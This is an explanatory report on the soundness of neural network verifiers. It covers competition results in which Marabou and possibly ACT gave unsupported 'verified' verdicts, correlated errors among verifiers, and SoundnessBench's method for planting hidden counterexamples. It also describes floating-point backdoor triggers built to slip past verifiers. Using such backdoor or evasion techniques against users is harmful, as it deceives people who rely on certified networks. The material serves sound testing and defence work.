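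### A benchmark without easy instances

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and uses attention layers to compute how much each patch should draw on every other patch. These layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and apply softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Both operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. For example, if u lies between 0 and 1 and v = 1 − u, the product uv never exceeds 0.25, but interval arithmetic treats u and v as independent and gives an upper bound of 1.

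The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark to encourage work on these architectures. Its two ViTs are small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. According to the team's description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the team took images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and allowed each number in an image to change by ε = 1/255. It then dropped nearly every image for which a gradient attack could find a counterexample in 100 steps from 1,000 starting points, as well as images that a simple bound-propagation method could easily verify. It drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network and set a time limit of 100 seconds.

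Each step removes instances that a method that needs little compute can settle, so the remaining instances are hard. SuperSimple, which relies on roughly the same two methods the team used as filters, solved none of the 200 instances.

Dropping the images with easy counterexamples also removes the instances that expose unsound verifiers. Suppose the attack breaks 400 of 1,000 candidate instances, simple bounds prove another 400, and 4 of the remaining 200 have counterexamples that the attack missed. A program that always answers "verified" is wrong on 404 of the 1,000, and any competitor with a decent attack can expose 400 of those errors. On the 200 instances left after filtering, the program is wrong only 4 times, and a competitor can expose one of those errors only by finding, within 100 seconds, a counterexample that an attack with 1,000 restarts missed.

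The proposers warn in their description that this version "may not be able to reflect soundness issues in verifiers" and refer readers to the work of Zhou and colleagues.

### Marabou in 2023

In the 2023 competition, which had seven teams, the verifier Marabou reported "verified" on 100% of the ViT benchmark. According to Zhou and colleagues, no participant could falsify any of the benchmark's instances. Without a counterexample, the competition's usual check could not test Marabou's claims.

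The α,β-CROWN team, which competed and had also proposed the benchmark, discovered the fault. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) explain the problem in a footnote to Marabou's entry in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. On the ViTs, Marabou first computed bounds and then passed the remaining problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. Gurobi could report "infeasible", meaning that no violating input exists, on problems where counterexamples were expected. The Marabou team was still looking for a solution when the report appeared.

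A fault of this kind can easily produce a perfect record, because every wrong "infeasible" becomes another "verified".

The report that discloses the fault also ranks Marabou second overall, behind α,β-CROWN. The scoring rules offered no obvious way to penalise individual ViT verdicts, because evidence that a solver is sometimes wrong isn't a counterexample to any particular instance.

Zhou and colleagues later measured how unreliable these verdicts were. They trained two very small ViTs, one with 25 inputs and one with 75, and planted ten counterexamples in each that strong attacks failed to find. The 2023 competition version of Marabou wrongly verified nine of the ten planted instances on the first network and all ten on the second. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT neither verified nor falsified any of the same instances.

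Marabou also wrongly claimed to verify all ten planted instances on one convolutional network that uses tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. Marabou's developers suspected its interaction with the part of Gurobi that handles quadratic problems, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause is unknown. The 2024 version of Marabou did not make this error on the tanh network and no longer supported ViTs.

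The experiment shows that a "verified" result from this version of Marabou gave almost no information about a ViT. It does not show that Marabou's verdicts on the competition benchmark were false. Many were probably true, since α,β-CROWN verified 123 of the benchmark's 200 instances in 2026.

### ACT in 2026

ACT is an open-source verifier from the University of New South Wales in Sydney. Kaulen and colleagues do not list it among the 2025 entrants. It took first place on the 2026 ViT benchmark, where it received credit for verifying all 200 instances, with no penalties, while α,β-CROWN verified 123.

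In an instance-by-instance comparison, α,β-CROWN appears to have verified every instance that Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT or N2v verified. That leaves 77 instances on which only ACT has a verdict.

These 77 verdicts also affected the other tools' scores, because each benchmark score is a percentage of the best tool's points. Without these verdicts, ACT and α,β-CROWN would have tied.

| Tool | Instances verified | Published score | Score without the 77 lone verdicts |
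|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 61.5 | 100 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 55.5 | 90.2 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 35.0 | 56.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 31.5 | 51.2 |
| N2v | 20 | 10.0 | 16.3 |

ACT's score is the same in both columns, but the 77 verdicts lowered every other tool's score. α,β-CROWN lost the most, 38.5 points. Without those verdicts, the overall ranking would have been the same, although N2v would have been within 10 points of Bright, the tool one place above it, instead of 16.

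Competitors found no counterexamples. If they had, the effect would have been much larger, because each one would have reduced ACT's total by 160 points. Five would have lowered it from 2,000 to 1,200, below α,β-CROWN's 1,230, and thirteen would have reduced ACT's benchmark score to zero.

### Evidence for and against ACT's verdicts

ACT's results on other benchmarks give some reason to trust it on ReLU networks. On six ReLU benchmarks (safeNLP, CORA, CIFAR-100, ReluSplitter, TLL Verify Bench and MalBeWare), other tools found counterexamples on at least 231 instances where ACT found none. A program that answered "verified" whenever its search failed would have been penalized on many of these instances. ACT received no penalty on any of the six benchmarks. It also has a built-in check for unsoundness that compares sampled runs of a network with the computed bounds.

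ViTs use different operations, though, and ACT's other results provide little evidence of how well it handles them. ACT earned credit on only one other benchmark whose networks use nonlinear functions besides ReLU. This was Dist Shift, which tests a handwritten-digit classifier on distorted images and includes sigmoid functions. It has 72 instances, 8 of which have known counterexamples. ACT verified the other 64, gave a valid counterexample for 1 of the 8, and was penalized on the remaining 7.

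Those seven penalties make up most of ACT's ten incorrect results, but the published totals don't show what caused them. ACT may have answered "verified" on all seven, which would mean it returned "verified" on 71 of the 72 instances and was unsound on these networks. Or it may have recognised the violations but failed to submit valid counterexamples. The second explanation has some support, because ACT's other three penalties, on the ACAS Xu networks, came from badly documented or false claims of a violation.

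No other benchmark tested ACT on transformers. The cGAN benchmark includes some transformers among its image generators, but ACT did not enter it. ACT also did not enter the competition's version of SoundnessBench, though that version contains no ViTs.

ACT's running times on the ViT instances also need explaining. Excluding startup time, ACT took between 0.82 and 1.47 seconds on every instance, whether other tools solved it easily or not at all. α,β-CROWN took less than 2 seconds on some instances and more than 70 on others. ACT's own times varied much more elsewhere, such as on TLL Verify Bench, where they grew with network size from about 1 second to more than 300.

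Constant times would make sense if ACT proved each property with a single pass of very tight bounds, without splitting the problem, or if a faulty step accepted every instance. The first explanation requires bounds far tighter than the simple ones used to filter the benchmark. Constant times don't prove a fault, because sound methods can be uniformly fast too. On the YOLO object-detection benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled most of its 66 instances in little more than 2 seconds each, while Vibecheck often needed more than 30 seconds to confirm the same verdicts.

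ACT's results on other image classifiers fit either account. On CIFAR-100 it verified 35 instances while α,β-CROWN verified 127, which makes its lead on the ViTs surprising. But the CIFAR-100 networks have more than 30 times as many parameters as the ViTs, and a method that works well on attention may still do poorly on large networks. ACT did better on ReluSplitter, where it verified 90 instances, more than NeuralSAT or PyRAT.

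The perfect score is itself a reason for some doubt. A sound verifier can verify all 200 instances only if none of them has a counterexample, and the filter doesn't guarantee that, because it removed only what one attack could find. Suppose that each of the 77 disputed instances independently has a 2% chance of containing a hidden counterexample. The chance that none of them does is then

0.98⁷⁷ ≈ 21%

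This rises to 68% if the chance per instance is 0.5%, and falls to 2% if it is 5%. A verifier that wrongly accepts every ViT property would score 200 out of 200 whatever the rate.

The share of instances that have a counterexample is unknown. α,β-CROWN found none on the 200 instances, but this is weak evidence that counterexamples are rare, because it also falsified none of the 20 planted instances on the small ViTs of Zhou and colleagues. If the share were 2%, only one or two of ACT's 77 verdicts would be false on average, so nearly all of them could be correct even if ACT had proved nothing.

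### How progress looks from outside

A lone claim can also be a real advance. When a verifier is the first to prove a property, no other verifier can yet confirm the result. If the organisers gave no credit for such claims, they would not reward the progress the competition is meant to encourage.

The leading tools have also verified instances that no other tool could on the other three benchmarks, and none of these claims has a known counterexample. α,β-CROWN was the only tool to verify two instances of VGGNet16, a large image classifier, which took it 1,051 and 1,103 seconds. It was also the only tool to verify two YOLO instances and at most ten instances of NN4Sys, the benchmark about components of computer systems. These claims cover at most 14 of 284 instances, a much smaller share than ACT's 77 out of 200, but competitors could refute them no more easily than ACT's. α,β-CROWN's reputation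 doesn't prove these claims correct either, since the library it uses to compute bounds once produced false verifications on networks with average pooling.

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark, which concerns the stability of a drone controller, allows a slightly better check. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each verified 68 of its 80 instances and found counterexamples on the other 12. No other tool verified any instance. The counterexamples show at least that neither tool simply returns "verified" on every instance.

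Longer runs could settle some of the 77 ViT instances. With more than 100 seconds per instance, other verifiers may prove the properties that hold, and a better search may find counterexamples to any that don't. More failed searches would leave the instances largely unresolved.

A quicker test would use the images that were discarded when the benchmark was built. An attack had already found counterexamples on many of them, for the same two networks and the same ε. If ACT's proof procedure returned "verified" on any of these, it would be unsound on ViTs, whatever the truth about the 77. If it returned "verified" on none, that would rule out a fault that makes it accept everything, but not an error that matters only when the margin is very small. The tester would first have to switch off ACT's own search for counterexamples, which would otherwise probably find the easy ones and return "falsified"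 before the proof procedure ran. The 20 planted instances of Zhou and colleagues largely avoid this problem, because attacks much stronger than those verifiers usually run failed to find their counterexamples.

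## Why can several verifiers agree and still be wrong?

ACT's 77 lone verdicts would look more credible if a second verifier had confirmed them, but how much more depends on whether both verifiers could have made the same mistake. Verifiers share libraries, commercial solvers, published methods and assumptions about arithmetic, and an error in any of these can lead several tools to the same false verification.

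### A bug in a shared library

The best-documented example is the average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The library treated a pooling layer's kernel size (the width of its window) and stride (the distance from one window to the next) as equal even when they weren't.

An invented layer shows what can go wrong. It takes six numbers, has kernel size 3 and stride 2, and outputs two means whose windows overlap at x₃:

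m₁ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 and m₂ = (x₃ + x₄ + x₅)/3

With a stride of 3, the second mean would instead be

m₂ = (x₄ + x₅ + x₆)/3

Either way the layer outputs two numbers, so the program doesn't stop with a size error. Suppose the region lets x₃ vary from 0 to 0.9 and fixes the other five numbers at 0, and the margin is h = 0.2 − m₂. At x₃ = 0.9 the second mean is 0.3 and the margin is −0.1, so the property is false. With the wrong stride, m₂ doesn't include x₃, so the verifier computes a margin of 0.2 for the whole region and reports "verified". In other networks the same error can make the lower bound too low, which may keep the verifier from proving a true property but doesn't produce a false proof.

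Zhou and colleagues exposed the bug by planting counterexamples in small networks with pooling layers. Their strong attacks failed to find the planted counterexamples in 20 instances across three networks. The researchers ran each tool in two configurations, one that splits on activations such as ReLUs and one that splits the input range. The table shows how many instances each configuration falsely verified.

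| Network | Planted instances | α,β-CROWN, activation splitting | α,β-CROWN, input splitting | NeuralSAT, activation splitting | NeuralSAT, input splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 (100%) | 6 (66.7%) | 9 (100%) | 3 (33.3%) |
| 75 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 10 (50%) | 7 (35%) | 10 (50%) | 4 (20%) |

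The second row is stronger evidence than the first, whose percentages come from a single instance. With activation splitting, both tools falsely verified every instance on the first two networks, so they gave the same ten wrong verdicts. Checking one tool against the other would have seemed to confirm all ten.

Comparing results with other verifiers might not have exposed the bug. PyRAT neither verified nor falsified any of the 20 instances, so its results couldn't contradict a claim of "verified". The two versions of Marabou in the test also verified none of them, but each falsified all the instances on exactly one of the three networks. The published averages don't show which one. If it was the network with nine instances, a comparison with Marabou would have exposed the bug on all nine, but if it was the network with ten, the comparison would not have exposed it at all.

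The bug also made both tools look unusually capable. Some benchmark instances have no planted counterexample. With activation splitting, each tool verified 75% of these instances on the networks with a pooling layer. On otherwise identical networks without that layer, α,β-CROWN verified 45% and NeuralSAT verified 47.5%. Zhou and colleagues mark the 75% figures as probably unsound.

auto_LiRPA's developers corrected the library after receiving the test cases, and both verifiers have since adopted the corrected version. The bug had affected both verifiers because they share the library's code, so a single correction fixed both.

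### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two tools each give a wrong verdict on 100 of 10,000 instances, or 1%. If their errors are independent, the second tool is wrong on 1% of the first tool's 100 errors, so the two agree on a wrong verdict once in 10,000 instances.

Suppose two verifiers each give a wrong verdict on 100 of 10,000 instances, and half of each tool's errors come from a part they share. They make those 50 errors on the same instances. Each tool's other 50 errors are independent of the other tool's, and the two sets coincide on only about 0.25 instances on average. The tools therefore agree on a wrong verdict about 50 times in 10,000, compared with about once if all their errors were independent.

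More generally, let r be each tool's error rate and s the share of its errors that come from the common part. The probability that n tools are all wrong on the same instance is roughly

sr + ((1 − s)r)ⁿ

| Share of errors from the common part | Two tools both wrong | Three tools all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

As an illustration, adding a third verifier with a 1% error rate cuts the rate of unanimous errors by a factor of a hundred if its errors are independent of the other two's, but barely changes that rate if the third verifier contains the part the first two share.

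Tools that share nothing can also err together, because some instances are harder than others. Suppose two unrelated tools never err on nine tenths of the instances, and each errs on 10% of the remaining tenth. Each tool's overall error rate is still 1%, but both are wrong on 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of all instances. That is ten times the 0.01% expected if their errors were spread evenly. In general, if each tool has probability θ of erring on a particular instance, the probability that both err is the average of θ² over all instances, which equals the square of the average of θ plus its variance.

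### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers studied this problem long before neural network verifiers existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a system runs all the versions and adopts the majority's output. The argument for this method assumes that the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in a 1986 experiment, which *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes and repeats.

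Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and did not communicate. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the main trial, which ran all 27 on a million random cases. Programs failed on the same cases significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In a later analysis, the team traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations that the specification required.

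These programmers didn't share a library, so shared code can't explain the result. According to Ron and colleagues' summary, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee argued that people working from one specification tend to misread its unclear passages in the same way, especially if they have similar training. Peter Bishop also identified gaps and ambiguities in specifications as an important source of shared faults.

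Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller argued that programs can be more reliable in combination if teams deliberately develop them with different methods. Les Hatton also failed to find independent errors in a partial replication, but showed that several versions can still be worth having. The same applies to verifiers. A second tool that catches only half of the first tool's errors is still useful, but we can't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both are wrong.

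### What the 2026 entrants have in common

The tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce show where the competition's entrants could make the same mistake. The entrants bound networks using interval arithmetic, the linear bounds of the CROWN family, zonotopes and star sets. A zonotope is built by adding line segments to a central point, a construction that tracks how different values vary together. Star sets describe a region by linear constraints, so tools that use them often need a linear-programming solver.

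| Tool | Bounding method | Library or solver |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | CROWN family | auto_LiRPA, Gurobi |
| Vibecheck | α-CROWN style, zonotopes, star sets | Gurobi |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | none named |
| NeuralSAT | linear bounds | auto_LiRPA, Gurobi |
| NNV | star sets, zonotopes | MATLAB |
| CORA | zonotopes | MATLAB |
| Bright | CROWN family, rewritten in JAX | Gurobi |
| N2v | star sets, zonotopes | HiGHS |
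| SuperSimple | CROWN family | auto_LiRPA |
| ACT | bounds from abstract execution | Gurobi (optional) |
| nnenum | star sets | GLPK, Gurobi (optional) |
| SobolBox | estimates from sampling | Z3 |
| Agate | interval arithmetic | none named |

Three of the thirteen tools rely on auto_LiRPA. Four need a Gurobi licence, including three of the top four, and two more can use Gurobi. There are also fewer teams than tools, because Stony Brook University entered both nnenum and Vibecheck, and Vanderbilt University entered both NNV and its successor N2v, which is written in a different programming language.

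Two tools that call the same solver don't necessarily fail together. Marabou's false verdicts in 2023 probably came from its interaction with Gurobi, and another tool may use the solver without triggering that fault. An error inside the solver would be more dangerous. alabsystems' *ny*, an early-stage verifier outside the competition, avoids this risk by barring third-party solvers from any code that decides a verdict. The drawback is that its verdicts depend on a solver that probably has far fewer users than Gurobi.

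Reimplementing a published method doesn't protect against mistakes in the method itself. Bright's developers wrote their own version of the CROWN methods, so a coding error in auto_LiRPA wouldn't affect Bright, but a mistake in the published mathematics would affect both.

When each team wrote its own parser for the VNN-LIB property format, differences between the parsers could show up as conflicting verdicts. Version 2.0 of the format has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers in several languages, which removes the sort of ambiguity that Bishop described. But if many teams adopt the same parser and it has a bug, they will all misread a property in the same way.

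Going by their descriptions, PyRAT is a better check on α,β-CROWN than NeuralSAT or SuperSimple, because it uses a different bounding method and its description mentions no library shared with α,β-CROWN. This matters for the vision transformers in the previous section, where PyRAT appears to have confirmed 70 of α,β-CROWN's 123 verdicts. Most of the confirmation for the other 53 comes from Vibecheck, which borrows ideas from the CROWN family and also uses Gurobi.

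The 2026 penalties show that tools that share a library can still have very different faults. α,β-CROWN had only one incorrect result, so at least 93 of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect results were on instances where α,β-CROWN received no penalty. But this doesn't show that shared errors are rare, because an error that all the capable tools make isn't penalized.

### Vibecheck and AI-written verifiers

An AI system wrote Vibecheck's code, which raises a new question about the verifier's independence from others. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, mostly used the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points, within 3% of the winner's 2,344.0, and the organisers credited it with 1,947 "verified" verdicts and no incorrect results.

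In their entry in the competition report, Vibecheck's developers list the techniques it combines, including a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they call "maybe new". They describe no soundness tests there, and refer readers to a blog post by Bak for the development process. The competition was therefore an important outside test. Vibecheck's clean record rules out gross faults like those that earned nnenum and NeuralSAT dozens of penalties, at least on instances where some competitor had a counterexample.

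Vibecheck's record is weaker evidence about its proof procedure than the large number of instances suggests. When a tool finds a counterexample by searching, it does not rely on its proof procedure for that instance, and Vibecheck found 1,161 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN received credit for 1,182, so it found a violation on at least 21 instances where Vibecheck did not. On those instances, Vibecheck avoided a penalty by not claiming a proof, except perhaps where α,β-CROWN's counterexample was valid only within the numerical tolerance and could not have refuted another tool's claim.

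Two studies from 2026 examine whether AI-written programs fail independently, though they cover ordinary programs rather than verifiers. Ron and colleagues gave the specification from Knight and Leveson's experiment to AI coding agents, in 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million random cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 of those cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The same few bugs recurred in programs by different agents and in different languages, and most of these bugs came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

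Voting still removed two thirds of the failures. A single program failed on 387 of the million cases on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, voting would have removed more than 99.9% of the failures, leaving an average of about 0.3 per group. The 115 expected joint failures spread over 1,128 pairs of programs give about 0.1 per pair, and a group of three contains three pairs.

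A wider study found a similar pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests independently, they should share FᵢFⱼ/T failures on average, so two that each fail 10 of 100 tests should share one. The programs shared far more than that. A vote among five programs raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, that percentage fell below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

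If several teams in a future competition build verifiers with the same AI model, agreement between those verifiers will be weaker evidence than agreement between tools with separate origins, even if the teams never share code. The results of both studies apply less directly to Vibecheck, because they come from comparing AI-written programs with one another. When Vibecheck agrees with α,β-CROWN or PyRAT, it agrees with a tool that predates such coding agents. Nobody has measured how often an AI-written verifier repeats the errors of these older tools, but it could do so if the model learned from their public code or the papers behind them.

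Verifiers can also agree because one was developed to match another. A team with no ground truth may debug its verifier until its verdicts match those of an established tool on old benchmarks. If the established tool is wrong on some of them, the new one will be wrong there too, and their agreement is not independent confirmation. AI agents make this easier because they can test and repair a verifier repeatedly and very quickly. There is no evidence that Vibecheck's developers worked this way.

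### The shared assumption of exact arithmetic

Verifiers that share no code can still make the same mistake if they all analyze an idealized version of the network instead of the one in use. Most of them model the network as computing with real numbers, but in use it computes with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits.

In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) has an exact representation. Around 10¹⁶, only every second whole number does. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms:

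(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

In the first line, 10¹⁶ + 1 falls halfway between two representable numbers and rounds back to 10¹⁶, so the 1 disappears. The second line gives the exact answer. Computers routinely change the order of operations in such sums, for example to divide the work among the cores of a graphics processor.

Suppose a network computes this sum, s, as part of its margin h = s − 0.5. In exact arithmetic, s is 1 and the margin is always 0.5, so the property holds. On a computer that adds from left to right, s is 0 and the margin is −0.5 for every input. A verifier that computes 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ first gets exactly 1 and reports "verified", even though the property fails for the network deployed on that computer.

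Careful rounding doesn't always close this gap. Sound interval arithmetic rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. If the verifier adds from left to right, it encloses 10¹⁶ + 1 between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁶ + 2, and the final interval, from 0 to 2, covers both possible results, 0 and 1. If it uses the other order, no rounding occurs, and the interval contains only 1. Szász and colleagues proved in 2025 that when the order of operations can vary, interval arithmetic will, for some sums and orders, miss a result that the deployed network can produce. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the ideal network, and practically sound if it correctly bounds the deployed one.

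To show the consequences, they hid triggers in a classifier of handwritten digits. Each trigger is a unit that adds constants, and its result depends on the numerical precision or the order of addition. That result determines whether a backdoor activates and changes the classifier's answers. The classifier was right on 98.11% of test images with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active. In one case, changing the number of images processed at a time from one to ten was enough to change whether the backdoor was active.

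The researchers built one backdoor trigger that responds to precision and three that respond to the order of addition and are increasingly hard for verifiers to detect. They tested ten configurations of eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A configuration passed if it verified none of 100 test images, since the backdoor can make the classifier fail on all of them.

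| Trigger | Environments that activated the backdoor | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The verifiers use quite different bounding methods, yet every configuration failed on two of the four triggers. Comparing their results on those triggers would have shown complete agreement. Four configurations passed on the "harder" trigger, but Szász and colleagues attributed this to luck, such as intervals that happened to be wide enough.

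The hardest trigger is the most open to objection, because none of the eight environments activated it. It adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it. In that order the result is 512. If a computer starts from 2⁵³, rounding removes every 1 and the result is 0, but few orders of addition have this effect. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should cover such orders anyway, because it is very difficult to list all the orders that a complex system might use. The precision trigger doesn't depend on this argument, because it worked in an ordinary environment, and all ten configurations missed it.

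These are deliberate attacks, though. Ordinary training doesn't produce units that add and subtract 2⁵³, and changing the order of addition in an ordinary network usually changes only the last digits of the output. That difference can still matter when the margin is close to zero. Users face a larger risk when they rely on a verifier to certify a network from someone they don't trust.

Earlier attacks exploited related weaknesses. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2021) constructed cases where verification and deployment use different precision. Dániel Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited numerical errors inside the verifiers' optimisation solvers. When Szász and colleagues repeated the Zombori attack, it still misled MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, three of the eight configurations that produced a result. Tsao and Talbot also describe a significant gap between the theoretical soundness of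 verifiers and their implementations in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, and connect it with standard floating-point arithmetic.

The competition doesn't test for this gap systematically. Its organisers run each submitted counterexample in one fixed software environment, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result may differ from what it would be under the exact arithmetic that many verification algorithms assume. PyRAT's developers claim soundness under floating-point arithmetic only for CPU calculations, and they entered the tool on a machine with a GPU.

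One possible remedy is to verify the code that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* attempts this, but most runs in its trial were inconclusive. Another remedy is to fix the order of every operation in the deployed network and have the verifier use the same order, precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic is then sound for the deployed network as well. But such a proof holds only for that environment, and even changing the number of images processed at once could require a new proof.

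## How can a counterexample be planted and kept hidden?

Comparing verifiers can't expose an error when they all make the same one, or when only one of them can settle the instance. A tester who already knows a counterexample doesn't need the comparison, because a "verified" result on that instance is wrong even if no other program can find the counterexample.

The hard part is hiding the counterexample from the attack that most verifiers run early on. If the attack finds it, the verifier correctly returns "falsified", and any error in its proof procedure goes undetected. Zhou and colleagues therefore built SoundnessBench, a set of small networks with planted counterexamples that strong attacks fail to find. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues had planted counterexamples in 2022 to expose weak attacks, so they had no reason to hide them from strong ones.

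### A hidden counterexample in one dimension

A network with a single input is enough to show what hiding means. Suppose its margin is

h(x) = 0.3 − 0.2x − 0.508 T(x), for x between −1 and 1

T(x) = max(0, 1 − 1000 |x + 0.99|)

T is a narrow spike, which three ReLUs can produce. It equals 1 at x = −0.99 and 0 at every point more than 0.001 away. Without the spike, the margin would never drop below 0.1. At x = −0.99, the spike lowers the margin from 0.498 to −0.01, so the property fails, but only for inputs within about 0.00002 of that point.

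A gradient attack that starts to the right of the spike moves further right, because h decreases in that direction, and ends at x = 1 with a margin of 0.1. Only starting points between −1 and −0.989 can lead to the counterexample, and they make up 0.55% of the region. Even from there, an attack with steps longer than 0.002 can jump over the spike. If each of 25 inputs had to start in such a narrow range, the share of useful starting points would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁷.

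A complete verifier can find the counterexample without a lucky start by splitting the region at −0.991, −0.99 and −0.989, where the three ReLUs switch on or off. The margin is linear on each piece, so computing it at the endpoints reveals the −0.01. A verifier that loses a piece or miscalculates its bounds may report "verified", and the tester would know at once that this is wrong.

### Random data and points near the corners

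Zhou and colleagues produce such dips by training. They train each network on only 20 inputs, each a list of 10, 25 or 75 numbers drawn at random between −1 and 1, with a random label of 0 or 1. Within the region around an input x₀, each number can change by up to ε, which is 0.2 or 0.5. They redraw the inputs until no two regions overlap, so that a counterexample planted in one region cannot also lie in another.

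Ten of the 20 inputs receive a planted point, x*. To create it, the researchers shift every number in x₀ up or down at random, by between 98% and 100% of ε. With ε = 0.2, each number moves by 0.196 to 0.2. The planted point therefore lies close to a corner of the region and well away from x₀, which the network must give the opposite label. When x₀ has 25 numbers, the region has about 34 million corners, and when it has 75, the region has about 4 × 10²².

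The other ten inputs give ordinary instances with no planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume every instance has a counterexample. The correct verdict on an ordinary instance is uncertain unless a sound verifier settles it, so only the planted half has a guaranteed ground truth.

### Two objectives that pull against each other

The network has to misclassify each planted point and classify everything else in the regions correctly. Each goal has its own loss, a number that training is meant to reduce.

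The first loss concerns the planted points. Let y be the correct class and c the wrong class that the network should choose at x*. The loss is the average over the ten planted points of

max(0, f_y(x*) − f_c(x*) + λ), with λ = 0.01

Zhou and colleagues' printed formula evaluates f_y at x₀ instead of x*. This is probably a mistake, because their definition of a counterexample compares both scores at the planted point, x*.

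If the correct class leads by 0.5 at x*, the loss is 0.51. It falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, and a larger lead doesn't reduce it further. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the lead grows. With two classes, it equals ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the wrong class's lead. It is 0.693 when the classes are tied, 0.688 at a lead of 0.01, and 0.007 at a lead of 5. Training with it would make the dip much deeper, and Zhou and colleagues found that deep dips are easier for attacks to detect.

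The second loss is adversarial training, a standard way to make networks robust. In every round, an attack searches each of the 20 regions for the perturbation δ that does most to make the network wrong, using up to 150 starting points and 150 steps. The network then trains to classify those perturbed inputs correctly. The loss is the average, over all 20 inputs and their w most recent perturbations, of

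CE( f(x₀ + δ), y ), with w = 300

where CE is cross-entropy. Training minimises the sum of the two losses over 5,000 rounds.

The losses conflict because each planted point lies inside a region where the second loss trains the network to predict the correct class. Whenever the attack finds the misclassified area around a planted point, adversarial training starts to correct it, and the first loss restores it. Both losses can be small together only if this area is so narrow that the attack keeps missing it.

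Ordinary adversarial training uses only the newest perturbation (a window of w = 1). Zhou and colleagues found that the network then corrects its answer at the newest point but often gets earlier points wrong again, so training has difficulty converging. With a window of 300, each round trains on up to 6,000 perturbed inputs, which makes the network less likely to lose the correct answers it learned on older ones.

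The researchers tested both techniques on a network with one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across the whole input. They trained five networks for each combination of settings and counted how many of the ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden.

| Inputs, ε | Window 1 or 10 | Window 100 | Window 300 | Without the margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 0.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
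| 75, 0.2 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| 25, 0.5 | 0 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 0.4 |
| 75, 0.5 | 0 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 0 |

With a window of 1 or 10, the method never produced a hidden counterexample. It produced an average of 0.7 per network without the margin loss and about 7.4 with both techniques. In the last row, a window of 100 worked better than one of 300, so a longer window isn't always better. The experiment covers only one architecture, and the results also depend on chance. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network with a pooling layer five times, they got 9, 10, 9, 9 and 4 hidden counterexamples.

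### Filtering with stronger attacks

A stronger attack may find a counterexample that the training attack missed. After training, the researchers attacked every region again from 1,000 starting points, with up to 5,000 steps each. They also ran AutoAttack, a standard package that combines several kinds of attack. They kept a planted instance only if all of these attacks failed.

The final set has 26 networks of nine architectures, with 260 ordinary instances and 206 hidden counterexamples. All 260 planted points violated their properties, but the stronger attacks ruled out 54 of the instances. All 20 planted instances remained for the two vision transformers (ViTs), but only one of 20 remained for the two pooling networks with ε = 0.2. The attacks found no counterexample on any ordinary instance.

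For two networks, Zhou and colleagues also measured how far the planted points are from the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. The average distance was 0.00026 (0.05% of the region's radius) in a pooling network with ε = 0.5, and 0.00073 (0.4%) in a ViT with ε = 0.2. They found these distances with an attack, so the true distances may be smaller.

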